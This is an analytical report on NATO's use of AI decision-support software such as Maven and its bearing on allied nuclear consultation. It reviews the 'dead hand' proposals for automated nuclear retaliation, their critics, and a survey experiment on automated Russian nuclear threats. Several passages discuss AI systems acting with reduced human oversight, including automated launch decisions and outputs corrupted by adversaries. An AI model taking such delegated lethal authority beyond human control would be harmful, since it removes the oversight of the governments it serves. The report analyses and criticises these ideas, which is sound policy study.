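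France and Germany have agreed to examine a European alternative to Maven, starting with Arcadia, a French command system that the French army tested in a NATO exercise in June 2026. TNW's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival* also reports that a senior NATO commander saw no real European alternative. According to TNW's *Berlin fears France's Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*, German government notes warn against replacing dependence on an American company with dependence on a French one. TNW had not seen the notes.

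David denies that NATO has given up control. He told AFCEA that NATO owns all the data, keeps them on its own servers in its own data centre and controls every software update. A Palantir representative added that the alliance owns the software. If all this is accurate, it addresses much of the worry that the company could read or sell NATO's secrets. The allies would still not know how well they could maintain and improve the system if Palantir stopped helping them, or if Washington told it to stop. They could keep running the last version, but an enemy would be adapting to it.

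Chatham House's *For NATO’s collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025) describes a wider version of this problem. Europe's armed forces have long relied on infrastructure under US control, and their governments now find American politics unpredictable. Nuclear consultation adds a difficulty, because allies might need the system in order to disagree with the United States. If Washington concluded that NATO's front was about to collapse and that it had to consider nuclear use, a government that thought the front could hold for another week would need its own grounds for saying so. It would have more trouble finding them if its officers used American software and saw mainly American intelligence.

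A European system could provide a second opinion, as long as it also had separate sources. If it took in only Maven's data, it would just display the same information again. Two systems would also cost more and could disagree during a crisis, when staff would have to spend time finding out why. That delay might be worthwhile before a nuclear decision, but commanders trying to stop a conventional attack would probably resent it.

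### The nuclear planners' statement of June 2026

On 18 June, four days before Maven reached full capability, the ministers of the NPG issued a one-paragraph statement, their first public one since 2007 (NATO, 2026). They called the alliance's strategic nuclear forces "the supreme guarantee of Allied security". They agreed to adapt, to modernize NATO's nuclear capabilities and to strengthen its nuclear planning capacity, and they promised to invest in the forces needed for the nuclear mission. They did not mention AI, consultation or the time available for a decision.

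UK Defence Journal asked an unnamed senior NATO official what strengthening planning capacity involved. The official said it meant keeping the nuclear capability flexible and credible, which required the right planning and communications so that allies could decide "at the speed of relevance".

The phrase is common at NATO. The head of its air command programme used it about contracts signed on 7 July, according to NCIA's *NATO accelerates transformation of Air Command and Control with key contract awards*, and Allied Command Transformation uses it for AI. The phrase leaves open how fast a decision must be and who judges when it would come too late. The official could have meant that a better communications network might bring ambassadors their instructions sooner and leave them longer to talk, or equally that allies should answer sooner.

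The official did not connect the NPG's plans with Maven or any other AI system. The official attributed the statement to years of work and NATO's renewed attention to deterrence, and declined to tie it to a single event. The statement is evidence that ministers want better nuclear planning, and the official's remark is evidence that NATO cares how quickly allies can decide, but neither is evidence that NATO plans to use AI for nuclear planning or decisions.

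### What NATO's AI principles leave open

NATO has general rules for AI. In discussing AI in wargames, Allied Command Transformation associates the alliance's Principles of Responsible Use with human oversight, transparency and reliability. NATO's revised AI strategy calls for good data, rigorous testing and protection against hostile uses of AI. A Data and AI Review Board oversees how the alliance applies these rules. Allied Command Transformation leads the board jointly with one of NATO's assistant secretaries general.

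These terms leave room for interpretation. Human oversight could mean that an officer examines each recommendation, or that the officer watches a fast process and steps in when something looks wrong. Both ideas appear in Task Force Maven's statements. David promises to keep a person "in the loop for lethal engagement". Lubecke told AFCEA that machines must communicate directly with other machines and that people should become involved only "when they have to", while keeping enough influence to change the course of a losing battle. The two statements can be consistent if the machines are exchanging positions and fuel levels, but they are harder to reconcile if the exchange determines which target an officer will be asked to approve and leaves the officer a minute to decide.

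Transparency requires deciding who should be able to see how the software reached its output. An engineer may have a full record of a model's sources while a minister has only the summary. In a nuclear consultation, more than thirty governments might need to know whether software had influenced the assessment, and some would not have permission to see the data behind it. General principles cannot resolve that problem in advance, so NATO would have to agree on what every ally must be told, even when intelligence services wanted to protect their sources.

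Software that advises governments during nuclear consultations is also hard to test for reliability, because there have been no real consultations to test it against. NATO can more easily test whether software recognizes a tank, or count the documents that AI FELIX sends to the wrong office. For consultations, exercises can supply part of the evidence if staff record the software's mistakes as carefully as the time it saves.

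The speed of development makes testing even harder. David expects NATO to have hundreds of people building new applications on Maven by the end of 2026. A data manager at the Joint Warfare Centre, which runs NATO's largest exercises, said his team could give users a working example "within days" (Joint Warfare Centre, 2026). David also welcomes the fact that full accreditation lets NATO make further software changes without repeating the whole approval process. But security approval does not test whether the software gives good advice, so a new application that is safe to run on a classified network could still rank the wrong report first.

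## What military planners have written about speed and political control

Military thinking about speed owes much to John Boyd, an American colonel who described combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. The side that does this faster can keep the other off balance. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an essay in the Defence Horizon Journal, examines how AI could affect each step. It suggests that Western forces may be especially well placed to benefit because they traditionally leave decisions to lower-ranking commanders.

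Only a few national leaders can make a nuclear decision in NATO. Officers, NATO staffs and defence colleges have written much about AI and speed, but very little about how either would affect nuclear consultation.

Their publications also differ in authority. A strategy that all the allies have approved is NATO policy. NATO-funded research presents the researcher's conclusions, and an officer's article the officer's opinion, even in a journal that a NATO command publishes. For example, NATO Allied Command Transformation helped publish the papers of a 2020 conference on AI and NATO decision-making, with a note that the opinions were the contributors' own.

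Official policy presents speed and consultation as compatible. Under NATO's 2024 digital strategy, a secure data-sharing system would improve political consultation as well as command, according to Kunertova's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (2026). NATO Allied Command Transformation promotes its AI prototypes partly as a way to "accelerate decision-making".

### A workshop on drones over the Baltic

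Kunertova's study comes closer than most to the question of nuclear use. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, published it in March 2026, and NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist funded it and was a partner in the project. It is research for NATO and does not set NATO policy. Kunertova asked how adversaries might counter AI-enabled forces over the next decade, and whether anyone might use a nuclear weapon to do it. She worked in three stages:

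1. Horizon scanning: she gathered evidence from open sources and interviews with experts on where military AI was heading and where it would be vulnerable.
2. Workshop: policy experts and scholars met in Washington to test her assumptions in two scripted discussions, one case being autonomous weapons and another a decision-support system. The meeting was closed and unclassified, and nobody may attribute what was said to a participant.
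3. Scenarios: she drew up four possible futures by combining two questions, whether AI gives armed forces a real advantage and whether it makes their adversaries feel more threatened.

The workshop scenario was a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region by enough AI-enabled drones to saturate the defences. Participants considered seven responses. The most drastic was a nuclear weapon tailored to produce a strong electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radiation that can disable electronics and that every nuclear explosion produces to some degree. The pulse from an explosion at a great height could cover a continent, while one from below 30 kilometres would affect a radius of roughly 5 to 16 kilometres. One weapon could in principle stop a whole swarm, but nobody can predict well what the pulse would do to modern electronics, and the enemy could not tell a small warhead from a large one.

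| Response | How participants placed it |
|---|---|
| Diplomatic action and electronic warfare, such as jamming | first, often at the same time |
| Conventional strikes, cyber operations, and lasers or microwaves | next |
| Economic sanctions | useful in the medium term, too slow as an immediate response |
| Nuclear weapon with an enhanced pulse | least probable and most escalatory; unacceptable over NATO territory |

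This order mixes how escalatory the responses seemed, how much participants preferred them and how quickly they work. Kunertova says participants ranked the responses by how escalatory they seemed, but she also describes the top two as the most preferred. Sanctions dropped out of the immediate options because they take time to work, which is unrelated to how dangerous they are.

She concludes that AI does not by itself raise or lower the nuclear threshold. Participants expected governments to react to the target, the physical damage and the casualties, whether or not software had guided the attack. They thought enemy troops close to the border would look more escalatory than an AI-powered swarm.

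She also concludes that the speed, autonomy and opacity of AI leave more room for error and misperception. Leaders short of time may rely on outputs that an enemy has corrupted, and a flood of poor data can confuse both the software and its users. Complex systems also fail by accident in ways that look like sabotage. If the software tracking drones over Lithuania stopped working during an attack, allied governments would want to know, before deciding how to respond, whether Russia had disabled it, and finding out could take longer than the attack. Interviewees and participants thought people were the weakest part of the system, ahead of data, algorithms and computing power, because people fall for phishing, misjudge evidence and lose the skills they hand over to machines.

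The workshop is weak evidence for the conclusion about the threshold. Kunertova does not say how many people took part or how far they disagreed, and outsiders cannot question them. She also does not describe a comparison with the same attack by ordinary drones, so the claim that AI makes no difference rests on what the participants believed. "Confirmed" is therefore too strong a word for what she says the workshop showed, that military AI is not escalatory. More participants would not have solved this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 and Strategic Stability Risks and Opportunities* (2025) describes a day-long workshop on AI in nuclear command with more than 60 officials, technical experts and members of civil society, but that workshop could also only collect informed opinion.

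Participants also rejected the nuclear option partly because it would break the taboo on nuclear use and set a bad precedent. Both objections are to the kind of weapon, which fits poorly with the view that only effects on the ground matter. Participants were also judging what NATO should do, and Russia may judge differently. Kunertova notes that Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine explicitly counts drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead to nuclear use, and that some experts inside and outside Russia class a nuclear pulse as electronic or information warfare.

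### Consensus as "latency"

Kunertova considers "guarded opportunism" the most likely future. In it, AI makes armed forces faster without making their adversaries much more alarmed, and cable cuts, intrusions into data centres and disinformation become routine. One of NATO's two main difficulties in this future is that it relies on member governments for some cyber operations. Waiting for them to act creates "latency" in a crisis where time is short, which could let such attacks escalate further.

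She recommends that the allies agree beforehand on what would trigger a response and "predelegate command authority" for situations with little time. Otherwise she expects paralysis. She treats political consultation in a fast crisis as a delay to remove, but her recommendation does not mention nuclear weapons and should not be read as a call to let commanders release them.

Predelegation would leave some political control, because governments would have to debate the triggers in peacetime. But a commander, rather than ministers, would judge whether an event was what those governments had in mind. The Athens Guidelines never settled who would make that judgement. A trigger such as "a large AI-enabled attack on allied infrastructure" would be hard to apply if half the sensors were down and Russia was calling the event an accident.

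Allies could use the workshop's ranking to limit the risk. Jamming can be temporary and kill nobody, so they could let commanders jam incoming drones at once while diplomats talked to Moscow and to one another, but still require governments to approve a strike on the launch site in Russia. Kunertova's recommendation would be safer if it divided authority this way.

Other recommendations in her study would also protect deliberation, though she does not present them that way. She wants NATO to rehearse backup communications, spread its data centres over more places and store shielded generators and radios near the front. If NATO's defences could survive for a day without their software, governments would have that day to find out what had happened. She also wants troops to practise questioning AI outputs without losing operational tempo, which will be difficult because checking takes time.

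### NATO's colleges and centres

The NATO Defense College in Rome took up AI earlier. In *Preparing for "NATO-mation"*, a short policy brief, Gilli (2019) called it understandable to worry that AI could raise the risk of military escalation. He added that people also seem to have an innate fear of machines that revolt. *NATO-Mation* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2020) is a longer research paper with a foreword by General André Lanata, who headed Allied Command Transformation at the time.

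Lanata wanted NATO to use AI to "out-think, out-perform, and out-pace" its adversaries, and to rethink how it is organized "with a prime focus on speed". He wrote that ethical reflection was essential but "must not slow us down" in exploring the technology. He was writing about research and procurement, where NATO, with its slow buying procedures, had to compete with a fast commercial industry. He also asked for clear decision processes and for "informed trust" in machines rather than blind faith. He did not mention nuclear weapons or consultation among allies in his foreword. The faster decisions he hoped for "at every NATO echelon" would presumably include those at the top, but he did not say what ministers should do with the time saved.

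The college also trains people in consultation, a slower part of NATO's work. In June 2026 its Senior Course practised reaching agreement among allies in a simulated NATO crisis. The college's website reported the exercise, which covered negotiation, mediation and decision-making, under the heading "Building Consensus". The college has made no obvious attempt to connect this training with the case for speed it has published.

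The Joint Warfare Centre in Norway also keeps nuclear deterrence and AI apart. Its magazine, *The Three Swords*, is the centre's "authorized journal" (Joint Warfare Centre, 2024), so it is an official publication, but its articles are not doctrine. The cover of the December 2025 issue lists NATO nuclear deterrence separately from digitalization, automation and AI in training (Joint Warfare Centre, 2025). Covering both in one issue does not imply that NATO is combining them. In the issue's *Foreword*, the centre's commander, von Butler (2025), draws attention to an article on cognitive warfare, the struggle to influence how people think.

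Two centres of excellence have written more practical advice. NATO accredits such centres, but groups of member states run and pay for them, and they stand outside NATO's command structure. In March 2026 the Joint Air Power Competence Centre in Germany published *The JAPCC AI Handbook*, a guide for commanders. In it, Chochtoulas and Nayyar (2026), a retired Greek colonel and a serving Canadian officer, write that AI's real value lies in supporting human decisions, not replacing them. The centre sent the handbook to all NATO commands and to defence ministries, so ministry officials may learn from it what to ask about a system. Its summary, however, concerns commanders and does not mention consultation among governments.

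The NATO Command and Control Centre of Excellence (2025) asks which positions in a military decision need a person. Another of its papers recommends a balanced and adaptive approach to AI in command. In a NATO nuclear decision, the question would have to cover more than one person. An officer might check the evidence behind a request and a president might decide on it, and both would count as humans in the loop even if no other ally had heard about the request.

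*AI In The Line Of Fire*, also from the Defence Horizon Journal, deals directly with people who hold authority over nuclear weapons. It calls for transparency, trusted principles and training to keep them accountable for their decisions, and it warns of groupthink and overreliance on machines. Allied consultation could counter groupthink, since governments with different interests and their own intelligence services are less likely to make the same mistake. The essay's safeguards are designed for the person who gives the order, and would not by themselves give anyone else a chance to object.

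### A "dead hand" for the United States

Two American authors took the case for speed furthest. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin had designed courses on nuclear command for the US Air Force. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, an article for the online magazine War on the Rocks, proposed that the United States consider an automated system for nuclear retaliation. The name comes from a Soviet system, Perimeter, which could launch the remaining Soviet missiles if an attack cut off the leadership. The argument runs as follows:

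1. New weapons shorten the time for a response. Soviet bombers would have needed hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes and submarine missiles to about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile might leave six.
2. In that time the United States must detect the attack, decide on a response and direct its forces, before the attack destroys the means of doing so.
3. An adversary who thought that Washington could not manage this might be tempted to strike first.
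4. The president could therefore choose responses in advance. AI would detect an attack, pick the approved response that fitted it and order its execution.

Lowther later described this as changing the order from detect, decide and direct to decide, detect and direct. The American system would do more than Perimeter because it would assess the incoming attack and select the response.

The authors also discussed three alternatives. The United States could build forces that survive a first strike, strike first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to attack, or threaten its adversaries with equally short warning until they agreed to arms control. They said that choosing among the four options was not their main concern, and conceded that AI might ease the time pressure only "to a small degree".

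The proposal was more definite by 2024, when Lowther and McGiffin suggested in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* that a new president go through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would detect an attack and show the president the response closest to the one chosen earlier. In automatic mode, it would carry out that response. During a crisis, a president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary, in the hope of deterring an attack. Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises and would have under ten minutes to make a decision they had never practised. That is a fair criticism of the present arrangement, but presidents could rehearse without automating anything.

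To prevent false alarms, several algorithms of different design would have to agree before data moved forward, and people would step in if the algorithms disagreed. How well this works depends on whether the algorithms fail for different reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three algorithms gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong together on one day in a billion. But if a tenth of each algorithm's false alarms come from a fault in data they share, all three will be wrong together on about one day in 10,000.

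Lowther and McGiffin would also keep the rule that satellites and radars must both confirm an attack, which would catch many shared faults. But that check is weakest against low-flying cruise missiles, which give off little heat at launch and can evade radar. Those missiles are a large part of Lowther and McGiffin's case for the system.

Neither article mentions consulting allies, and the 2019 article discusses them only as possible targets of Russian nuclear strikes. The lack of consultation would change little in an all-out attack on the United States, because the Athens Guidelines never guaranteed much consultation in that case. The larger effect on NATO would come earlier, when the president switched the system to automatic. That could happen in the second week of a war in the Baltic, when there would be days to consult. Allies would have good reason to want a say, because a false alarm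 could then start a nuclear war without another human decision. But the guidelines cover the use of nuclear weapons, and switching the system to automatic would not count as use.

The paper does not suggest it, but a president choosing responses in the peacetime session with advisers could take the time to ask what allied governments thought of them. Dulles and Healey similarly wanted allies to settle as much as possible beforehand.

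### The replies

*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, summed up the proposal as giving AI "control over the launch button". Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that critics had attacked a straw man. He admitted that he and McGiffin had chosen a provocative title, but said they had offered the system as one of four options. He also thought it unfair to demand that AI be perfect, since people make mistakes under stress too and safety has always come from several layers of checks. Still, Field's summary was not far off, because in the system Lowther and McGiffin described, the president would approve the options and the machine would choose when to use them.

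The US Air Force's Air University posted the article on its website as *America Needs a Dead Hand*. This gave it a military audience but no official standing. Lowther's reply carries the usual disclaimer that its views are not those of the US government.

In the most thorough answer, *Whither Skynet?* (2019), Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction and an army reservist, argued that the new Russian weapons had not greatly shortened the time leaders have to decide. The Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile but slower over a long distance, so it could give leaders more warning. Nuclear torpedoes cannot reach command posts in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast could surprise Washington, but they had been able to do that for decades. He thought Russia built these weapons mainly to get past American missile defences.

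O'Brien also doubted that software could judge an attack in wartime. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that plays the board game Go better than any person. He replied that both players in Go can see every piece, while in a war the enemy would feed false data to the sensors and then start destroying them.

O'Brien did want AI in intelligence work, where it can give leaders information while they still have time to think. In 1962 American analysts had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base that stored nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. They did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. Software that made the connection in time could have warned Kennedy that the warheads might already be in Cuba when his commanders were planning to bomb and invade the island.

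O'Brien preferred to protect the ability to retaliate with mobile command posts, backup communications and missile submarines. He suggested equipping the next presidential aircraft to refuel in flight, so that a president could stay in the air for extra hours. Submarines could also carry a "letter of last resort", with orders to follow if the government no longer existed. Such a letter is a decision made in advance, like the president's choices in the automated system, but a crew would open it after the government had gone, whereas the automated system would act on a warning that might be wrong.

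### Keeping pace with machines, or making time

Lowther and McGiffin agree with O'Brien that AI should help detect attacks and that American nuclear command needs improvement. They disagree about what to do when leaders seem to have too little time to decide. Lowther and McGiffin would speed up the decision, in the extreme case by making it beforehand. O'Brien would instead spend the money on forces and command posts that make a quick decision unnecessary.

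O'Brien's approach depends on those forces surviving. Lowther and McGiffin accept that survivable forces might deter an attack, but object that the United States would have to suffer the attack before responding, with many dead and perhaps no leaders left to order a response. They also say that relying on such forces would require radical changes, such as putting land-based missiles on roads and railways. Shanahan warns that if AI can reliably find missile submarines and mobile launchers, states will lose confidence that they could retaliate and will have more reason to strike first. That would weaken O'Brien's case, but hiding the forces more effectively might still be a better remedy than speeding up the president's decision, which would not make submarines harder to find.

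Leaders could also feel rushed without good reason. In "minority report", one of Kunertova's less likely futures, AI gives nobody a decisive advantage, but each side believes the other is about to gain one. Nuclear powers begin to see routine exercises as cover for a surprise attack at machine speed. If a government automated its response because of this belief, it would give its adversaries a real reason to hurry.

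One of Lowther and McGiffin's alternatives is to threaten adversaries with shorter warning of an attack by placing missiles near their borders or coasts. Against Russia, some of those missiles would probably be based on NATO allies' territory, so allied governments would have to agree to host them. Lowther and McGiffin credit this kind of pressure with producing the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. Before the treaty, though, similar missiles had led Soviet intelligence to watch NATO's consultations for signs of an attack.

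In a conventional war in Europe, the two approaches can partly coexist. Air defences may have to fire at drones within seconds, which leaves no time to consult NATO's thirty-two governments about each one. That does not mean governments must decide on nuclear use nearly as fast. In 1969 the Americans feared that a fixed procedure would paralyse NATO, and that fear would be reasonable again if drones broke the front in two days. But reserves, ammunition stocks and working backup radios would do more to reduce that danger than a faster meeting in Brussels.

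Waiting would hurt some allies more than others. Each extra day of discussion might leave more of Estonia under occupation while Portugal lost nothing. Estonians might then prefer rules that let commanders act at once, as West German officials in the 1960s preferred a quick nuclear decision to a long debate. Lithuanians living near a possible target might want the opposite. Military writers on tempo mostly discuss one commander or one president, so they rarely have to ask which ally would suffer most from delay.

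For NATO, the argument for making time is stronger, at least outside a sudden missile attack. Making time reduces the pressure to act on a false or incomplete report, and it still works if the software turns out to be worse than expected. But it would not guarantee consultation, since a president could spend O'Brien's extra hours in the air without calling any ally.

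## An experiment with British legislators: automated nuclear threats against NATO

Lowther and McGiffin wanted automation to guarantee American retaliation after a surprise attack. An invader could instead use it to threaten that a computer will fire nuclear weapons at anyone who helps the invaded country. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested how British citizens and members of Parliament (MPs) would react to such a threat. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. In one version President Putin keeps control of the weapons, and in the other he has handed the decision to a machine.

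### Giving up the choice to back down

Automation is supposed to solve an old problem with nuclear threats:

1. Russia threatens a nuclear strike if NATO attacks its forces in Estonia.
2. If NATO attacks anyway, Putin has to choose. A strike could bring nuclear retaliation, so he would do better to back down.
3. NATO governments can work this out beforehand, so they may ignore the threat.
4. If Putin has already given the decision to a computer, he has no such choice left to make. Only NATO can still avoid the disaster.

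The usual comparison is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. This works only if the other driver sees it happen and can still steer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that allied governments would accept up to a 10 percent risk of a nuclear strike to save Estonia. They would intervene if they thought there was a 5 percent chance that Putin would carry out his threat, but not if they thought there was a 90 percent chance that a computer would. The automated threat would deter them even if Putin were no more willing to fight a nuclear war, because the strike would no longer depend on his willingness.

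Even with automation, people have to build the system and switch it on, and they may be able to override it. The strength of the commitment therefore depends on how firmly NATO believes they won't override it.

### Perimeter

The nearest real precedent is Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand", which entered service in 1985 and may still be active in some form. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, once the system was switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If not, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. Some accounts give the machinery a larger role.

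| | Perimeter | The system in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | to retaliate even if an attack had killed the leadership | to keep NATO from defending Estonia |
| Trigger | a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and no contact with leaders | a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft |
| Final decision | an officer in a bunker | a computer |

The difference in triggers affects the risk of an accident. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 would not have been enough to set off Perimeter, because no bomb had exploded. The system in the experiment would act on early-warning data, the kind of data that produced the 1983 false alarm, without an officer like Petrov to question it.

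### Three surveys

The scenario takes place in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Putin is still in power and Russia has invaded Estonia. He threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon against targets in Britain and other European countries "at the first sign" that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In both versions of the scenario, British and American intelligence confirm that he has given the order. In the automated version, they also confirm that the launch system is on.

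| Survey | Who took part | Which version they read |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 800 British citizens | one of the two, chosen at random |
| February 2024 | about 1,060 British citizens | one of the two, chosen at random |
| October 2024 | 117 MPs | both, in random order |

The 2023 survey stressed the contrast by telling respondents that either Putin or a computer would "ultimately" make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence from the later surveys because a real system might include an override. They showed both versions to every MP because a sample of 117 is small, and comparing each MP's two answers gives a more precise estimate than comparing two groups of about 58. An MP who reads both versions can easily guess what the researchers are testing, but Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that found such guessing has little effect on answers.

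Respondents estimated the percentage chance that Russia would use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line. They then rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they supported or opposed Britain joining other NATO forces in using missiles or strike aircraft. They also estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake, even if NATO respected the red line.

### What automation changed

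In the 2023 survey, respondents who read about the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher, on average, than those who read about the human-controlled one. They were also more reluctant to cross the red line, with 20 percent strongly opposed, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group. Between 42 and 47 percent still supported crossing it, depending on the version. Automation also raised the estimated chance of an accident by more than 13 points. In the 2024 public survey, automation again made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to cross the red line was no longer statistically significant.

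The MPs, by contrast, put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in both versions, and automation did not significantly change how likely they thought an accident was. But they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), an August 2026 summary for War on the Rocks, gives the public effect as "over 13 percentage points". The 2023 figure for that question was 12.3. The larger number may come from the 2024 survey, whose effect size the paper's main text does not give. The 12.3 points are a rise in the average estimate of the likelihood of a nuclear strike, not in the share of people who expect one. If everyone's estimate rose from 30 to 42 percent, the average would rise by 12 points, but nobody would have come to think a strike more likely than not.

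The MPs' nine points are also easy to misread. Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing* reported that MPs were more likely to support a "withdrawal" from the defence of Estonia, but the survey asked them about missiles and strike aircraft. Britain leads the NATO force stationed in Estonia, and an MP could oppose air strikes while wanting those troops to stay and fight. An MP who moved from mild support to having no view would also count towards the nine points.

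Among 117 MPs, nine points is a net change of ten or eleven people. The reported p-value is about 0.02, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about one time in fifty if automation had no effect. If the test was two-sided, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 1 to 17 points, so the data are compatible with either a very small effect or a large one.

The size of the effect also depends on how one measures support. An earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), reports the MPs' averages on the full seven-point scale, where higher numbers mean more opposition to crossing the red line. It also includes their answers to a vaguer warning from Putin that did not threaten nuclear use, which all of them read first. Average opposition was 2.5 after the vague warning, 2.8 after the human-controlled nuclear threat and 3.0 after the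 automated one. On this measure, making the threat explicit mattered about twice as much as automating it. When Schwartz and Horowitz reduced the scale to support or no support, automation mattered more. Support was 13 percentage points lower after the automated threat than after the vague warning, and automation accounted for about nine of those points. The result on the seven-point scale is also weaker evidence, because its p-value of about 0.04 comes from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value, putting it above the usual limit of 0.05.

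### Why MPs might yield to a threat they found no more believable

According to the commitment argument, people back down because they think a nuclear strike has become more likely. The MPs became more reluctant to cross the red line but did not think a strike was more likely, so the experiment supports the predicted effect among MPs better than the proposed reason for it. Even in the 2023 public survey, the change in perceived likelihood explained only a little over a quarter of the change in willingness to cross the red line.

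Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated threat, since the technology was unfamiliar and nobody can bargain with a computer. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument for avoiding the worst possible outcome even if it is unlikely. But someone who reasoned that way would also give in to a human-controlled threat with a 39 percent chance of nuclear use. A dislike of uncertainty is a more plausible explanation, because an MP may find an estimate of somewhere between 10 and 70 percent more frightening than one of about 40 percent.

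They also suggest that MPs might find it easier to explain a retreat to voters if they could point to an unprecedented machine. In that case, automation would help Russia by giving NATO's politicians an excuse, even if none of them thought the machine made a strike more likely.

### Would NATO believe it?

The scenario told respondents that intelligence agencies had confirmed the automated system existed. NATO would probably not have that certainty. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that leaders rarely like to give up personal control, that no state would show its source code to an enemy, and that if automated threats work, states have a reason to bluff. Putin could announce that the system was on but keep a secret way to switch it off, which would give him the benefit of the commitment without most of the danger, as long as nobody found out.

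The claim would be easier to believe if Russia tested the system where others could see it, or if its leaders staked their reputation on it in public. A government that was losing a war or distrusted its own officers might seem more willing to take the risk. Russia's past threats would also affect whether allies believed the claim. Desyatnikov (2026) argues in *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* that Russia's repeated warnings over Ukraine had proved hollow by late 2025. If so, allies might take an announcement about a launch computer as another hollow warning. But American intelligence agencies had at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 percent if Russian lines in southern Ukraine collapsed, so they took at least some threats seriously.

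Schwartz and Horowitz write that their results suggest even partial belief that the system is real could make states consider backing down. That is plausible, but the surveys did not test it. If people weighted the two possibilities by their probability, a public that saw a 50 percent chance that the system was real would raise its estimate of nuclear use by about 6 points instead of 12. The increase might be smaller, since an announcement that looks like a bluff could make Putin seem less serious.

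The answers were also hypothetical. MPs filling in a questionnaire have no constituents within range of a missile about to be launched, and they have not spoken to the Estonian government or heard the prime minister's advice. In a real crisis, fear might make them more cautious, or loyalty to an ally under attack might make them bolder. Most MPs are not nuclear experts, and only a few ministers would make the decision. Britain also has its own nuclear weapons, so the results may not apply to allies that rely on another country's.

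### One objection among thirty-two

A small effect could matter more in NATO because the alliance decides by consensus. Russia would have to frighten only one member government to stop the North Atlantic Council from ordering a joint operation.

If each of *n* allies objects with probability *p*, and each decides independently of the others, then:

**P(no one objects) = (1 − p)ⁿ**

For NATO's 32 members, with invented probabilities, this gives:

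| Chance that any one ally objects | Chance that no one objects |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | about 72 percent |
| 2 percent | about 52 percent |
| 5 percent | about 19 percent |
| 10 percent | about 3 percent |

If a threat raised each ally's chance of objecting from 2 to 5 percent, the chance of agreement would fall from about one in two to one in five. Support among MPs fell by nine percentage points, which is more than this three-point rise, but the two figures measure different things, because a government can lose some support in parliament and still vote for an operation.

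It is unrealistic to assume that allies would decide independently. Their governments would hear the same threat, share much of the same intelligence and talk to one another for days. Many would wait to see what Washington did. Suppose that in nine crises out of ten the allies are calm and each has a 1 percent chance of objecting, while in the tenth they are all alarmed and each has a 41 percent chance. The average is still 5 percent, but the chance that no one objects is about 65 percent instead of 19. Linked decisions would make agreement more common, but when it failed, many allies would object at once.

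Some allies are also less likely to object than others. Latvia, for example, would be unlikely to veto help for Estonia. If 31 allies were certain to agree and one had a 64 percent chance of objecting, the average chance of objecting would be 2 percent, but all 32 would agree only 36 percent of the time. Russia would therefore do best to threaten the most hesitant government, for instance by naming that country's cities as targets.

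The other allies could also try to overcome an objection by offering the reluctant ally a narrower operation or agreeing not to use its forces and bases. This bargaining takes time, during which Russian troops dig in.

### Acting without the others

Under Article 5, a veto in the NAC would not stop willing allies from fighting. Britain, Poland and the Baltic states could defend Estonia together under national command. They would lose the alliance's joint command and perhaps the use of some bases and airspace, but Russia would still face a war with several NATO members.

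An automated threat would make this freedom dangerous for the allies that had objected. In the scenario, Russia threatens Britain "and other European countries" if its sensors detect a NATO missile or strike aircraft. A radar could not show whether a Polish jet was flying with the NAC's approval. A country that had voted against the operation might still be hit because another ally went ahead, so it would have good reason to press that ally to stop. A Russian leader who still controlled the weapons could choose to spare the countries that had stayed out.

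The threat would also change when allies had time to talk. It has no deadline, so they could deliberate for as long as Estonia held out. But once an aircraft took off, the computer might respond within minutes, leaving no time for a message to Moscow or for nuclear consultation. Allies would therefore have to discuss their answer to a Russian nuclear strike before they decided on a conventional strike.

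Schwartz and Horowitz want NATO to prepare by wargaming automated nuclear threats and working out how to respond. In the earlier version of their paper, they also suggest that the target of a nuclear threat could declare beforehand that it will not back down, which would make retreating more embarrassing. Another advantage for NATO is that allies could debate such a declaration in peacetime, before Russia was threatening a particular government. But the declaration would also restrict NATO, and if Russia had really switched on its system, both sides would have given up their freedom to back down.

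## Language models in simulated nuclear crises: the effect of a deadline

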